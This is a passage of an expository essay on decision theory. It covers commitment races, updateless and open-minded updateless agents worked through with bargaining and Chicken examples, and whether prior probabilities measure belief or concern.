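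The outcome of such a race depends on who learns about whom, not on who acts first. A driver who works out that the other will never swerve is in the same position as one who sees the other throw out the steering wheel. Even thinking about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, since it may reveal a commitment that one would have been better off not knowing about.

Suppose that two agents each commit to punishing bullies, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later they meet, each makes a request it considers reasonable, and they end up in a lasting war. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that even clever agents might not see this danger in time, because the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that would reveal it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) notes that credible commitments could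 help AI systems cooperate, for example by letting each promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise, but could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked with Demski on updateless choice, argues that there is no general way to get the benefits of both learning and commitment. An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. Others can exploit that decision if it depends on the information, and otherwise the agent has made it from its prior, possibly after only a few seconds of thought. Soto concludes that no rule for deciding what to update on works for every prior. Agents with different priors will commit to different things, which is another form of the prior selection problem.

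Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never does better by staying ignorant, because it responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but added that the earlier self must still decide how later actions will depend on the news, and may decide badly.

Yudkowsky also argues that commitment races arise only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10, and one insists on $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The second person can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, and so gains nothing by insisting, however early they committed to it.

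This reply makes bullying unprofitable if both sides know what is fair. If each sincerely believes that its fair share is $6, each regards the other's fair share as $4. When one insists on $6, the other agrees with a probability just below 4/6, so they fail to reach a deal more than a third of the time. That is much better than certain conflict, but the failure rate still depends on how far apart their ideas of fairness are. Soto argues that nothing guarantees that separate agents will start with similar ideas.

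### Revising the prior without updating

An agent may also commit to a policy and later think of a relevant possibility that was missing from its prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), a closed-minded agent keeps to its policy when this happens, while an open-minded agent works out what weight it should have given the new possibility at the start and follows the policy that would have been best under that revised prior.

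In the example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who predicts her policy and moves first. Suppose she gets 3 if only the opponent swerves, 1 if only she swerves, and −7 if they crash. She decides never to swerve, expecting the opponent to foresee this and swerve. But the opponent drives straight, and Alice only then thinks of the possibility that some opponents are crazy and never swerve.

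Let p be the probability that Alice should have given at the start to her opponent being crazy. A policy of never swerving is worth 3(1 − p) − 7p, or 3 − 10p. A policy of swerving if the opponent drives on is worth 1 against either kind of opponent, because a normal one would predict it and drive on, as a crazy one would. Alice should therefore keep going if p is below 0.2 and swerve if it is above.

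Revising the prior in this way differs from updating on the evidence. If the opponent keeps going, an updating agent in Alice's place would conclude that the opponent is crazy, and would swerve, because a normal opponent would have predicted that Alice would never swerve and got out of the way. But if p is 0.1, an open-minded updateless Alice keeps going and crashes. Under the revised prior, a policy of never swerving was worthwhile because nine opponents in ten would have given way.

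Open-mindedness also makes Alice exploitable. Suppose p is 0.3. A normal opponent who knows how Alice thinks can drive straight on to make her think of crazy opponents. She then swerves and gets 1, though she would have got 3 if she had never considered them. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that no agent can always follow the best policy from its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. The paper favours following the best policy, arguing that shutting out new possibilities just to avoid exploitation gives too much weight to avoiding it.

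The proposal doesn't specify how much weight to give a new hypothesis. One suggestion is to keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged, but thinking of a new hypothesis can be evidence about the old ones. Adding hypotheses later can also weaken the guarantees of Bayesian prediction. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that one method of adding them loses the usual guarantee of converging to the true hypothesis, and offers a forward-looking version that preserves a form of it.

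An agent that could actually use a universal prior would have no new computable worlds to think of, so it could be open-minded only by revising the weights after discovering better principles for choosing them. An agent with limited computing power needs such revisions for a more basic reason. Demski and colleagues call its prior "terrible" because its earliest beliefs form before it has had time to think and are more or less arbitrary. Yet there is no theorem for telling which later changes of mind are improvements. The agent remains updateless if it lowers the weight of Lizard World because it has found a better principle, but it has updated if it does so because it has noticed that it is on Earth.

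### The prior as a measure of concern

It may be a mistake to think of these weights as beliefs at all. After the coin has landed, an updateless agent does not believe that the tails world is real, but it gives that world as much weight as before. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers four accounts of what prior weights could mean:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights say how likely each is to be that one.
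- All possible worlds are real, and the weights say how likely one is to be in each.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights say how much one cares about each.

Under the first three accounts, someone who has observed nothing has no information from which to set the weights. A universal prior does not avoid this problem, because it depends on the choice of universal machine, and nobody can say where the information in that choice came from. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* leans towards the fourth account, because people can care about what they like without justifying it by evidence.

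The mathematics of choice is compatible with this reading. An agent compares policies by multiplying each world's weight by the value of what happens there and adding the results. If we double a world's weight and halve all the values in it, the products stay the same, and so do the agent's choices. For example, a Lizard World with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and a reward of $470 million contributes about $450 to the value of refusing, as does one with a weight of 1/2 and a reward of $900. If Earth's weight also becomes 1/2 and everything there counts double, an agent using the new weights and values will always make the same choices as one using the originals, although the new agent considers Lizard World as likely as Earth and the original considers it a remote possibility.

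Matolcsi (2026) explains in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that betting odds do not separate probability from value either. Someone who thinks hyperinflation quite likely might still prefer a bet that pays one dollar if it doesn't happen to a bet that pays ten dollars if it does, because ten dollars would then buy almost nothing. A bet can reveal a probability only if the prize is worth the same in every case. Matolcsi suggests imagining that the prize is a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. This works for questions about rain or prices, but not for whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation.

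If weights express concern, one might ask why anyone should care about worlds where things go badly. A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suggested a "wishful thinking" prior, caring only about worlds where everything turns out well. The reply was that people do not care only about those worlds. Almost nobody would put all their savings into lottery tickets, even if convinced that all possible worlds were real. This is a fair description of how most people would behave, but it gives someone with different concerns no reason to change them.

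Reading the prior this way makes the choice of universal machine less troubling, because two people who choose different machines may care about different things. Their weights must still be coherent, and they can still miscalculate what follows from them. The regret bound also still holds, and it gives anyone who cares at least a little about forecasting well in every computable world a reason to give each of those worlds some weight. But even favoring short programs is now an ordinary preference, so someone who cares more about complicated worlds is not making a mistake.

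Matolcsi finds it hard to accept that probabilities are purely subjective. If a friend says there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, the friend seems to be wrong, not just to have unusual tastes. Demski likewise thinks that updateless choice needs some standard for priors beyond accuracy. The coin in counterfactual mugging landed heads, so the most accurate prior would have given heads a probability of one, and an agent with that prior would refuse to pay. Anyone who says that the coin was fair, and that the agent should therefore pay, is relying on some other standard. Demski suggests that a coin is fair if its toss belongs naturally to a long series in which about half land heads and the agent can find no pattern to exploit. Nobody has a comparable series of worlds in which to count how often lizards are in charge.
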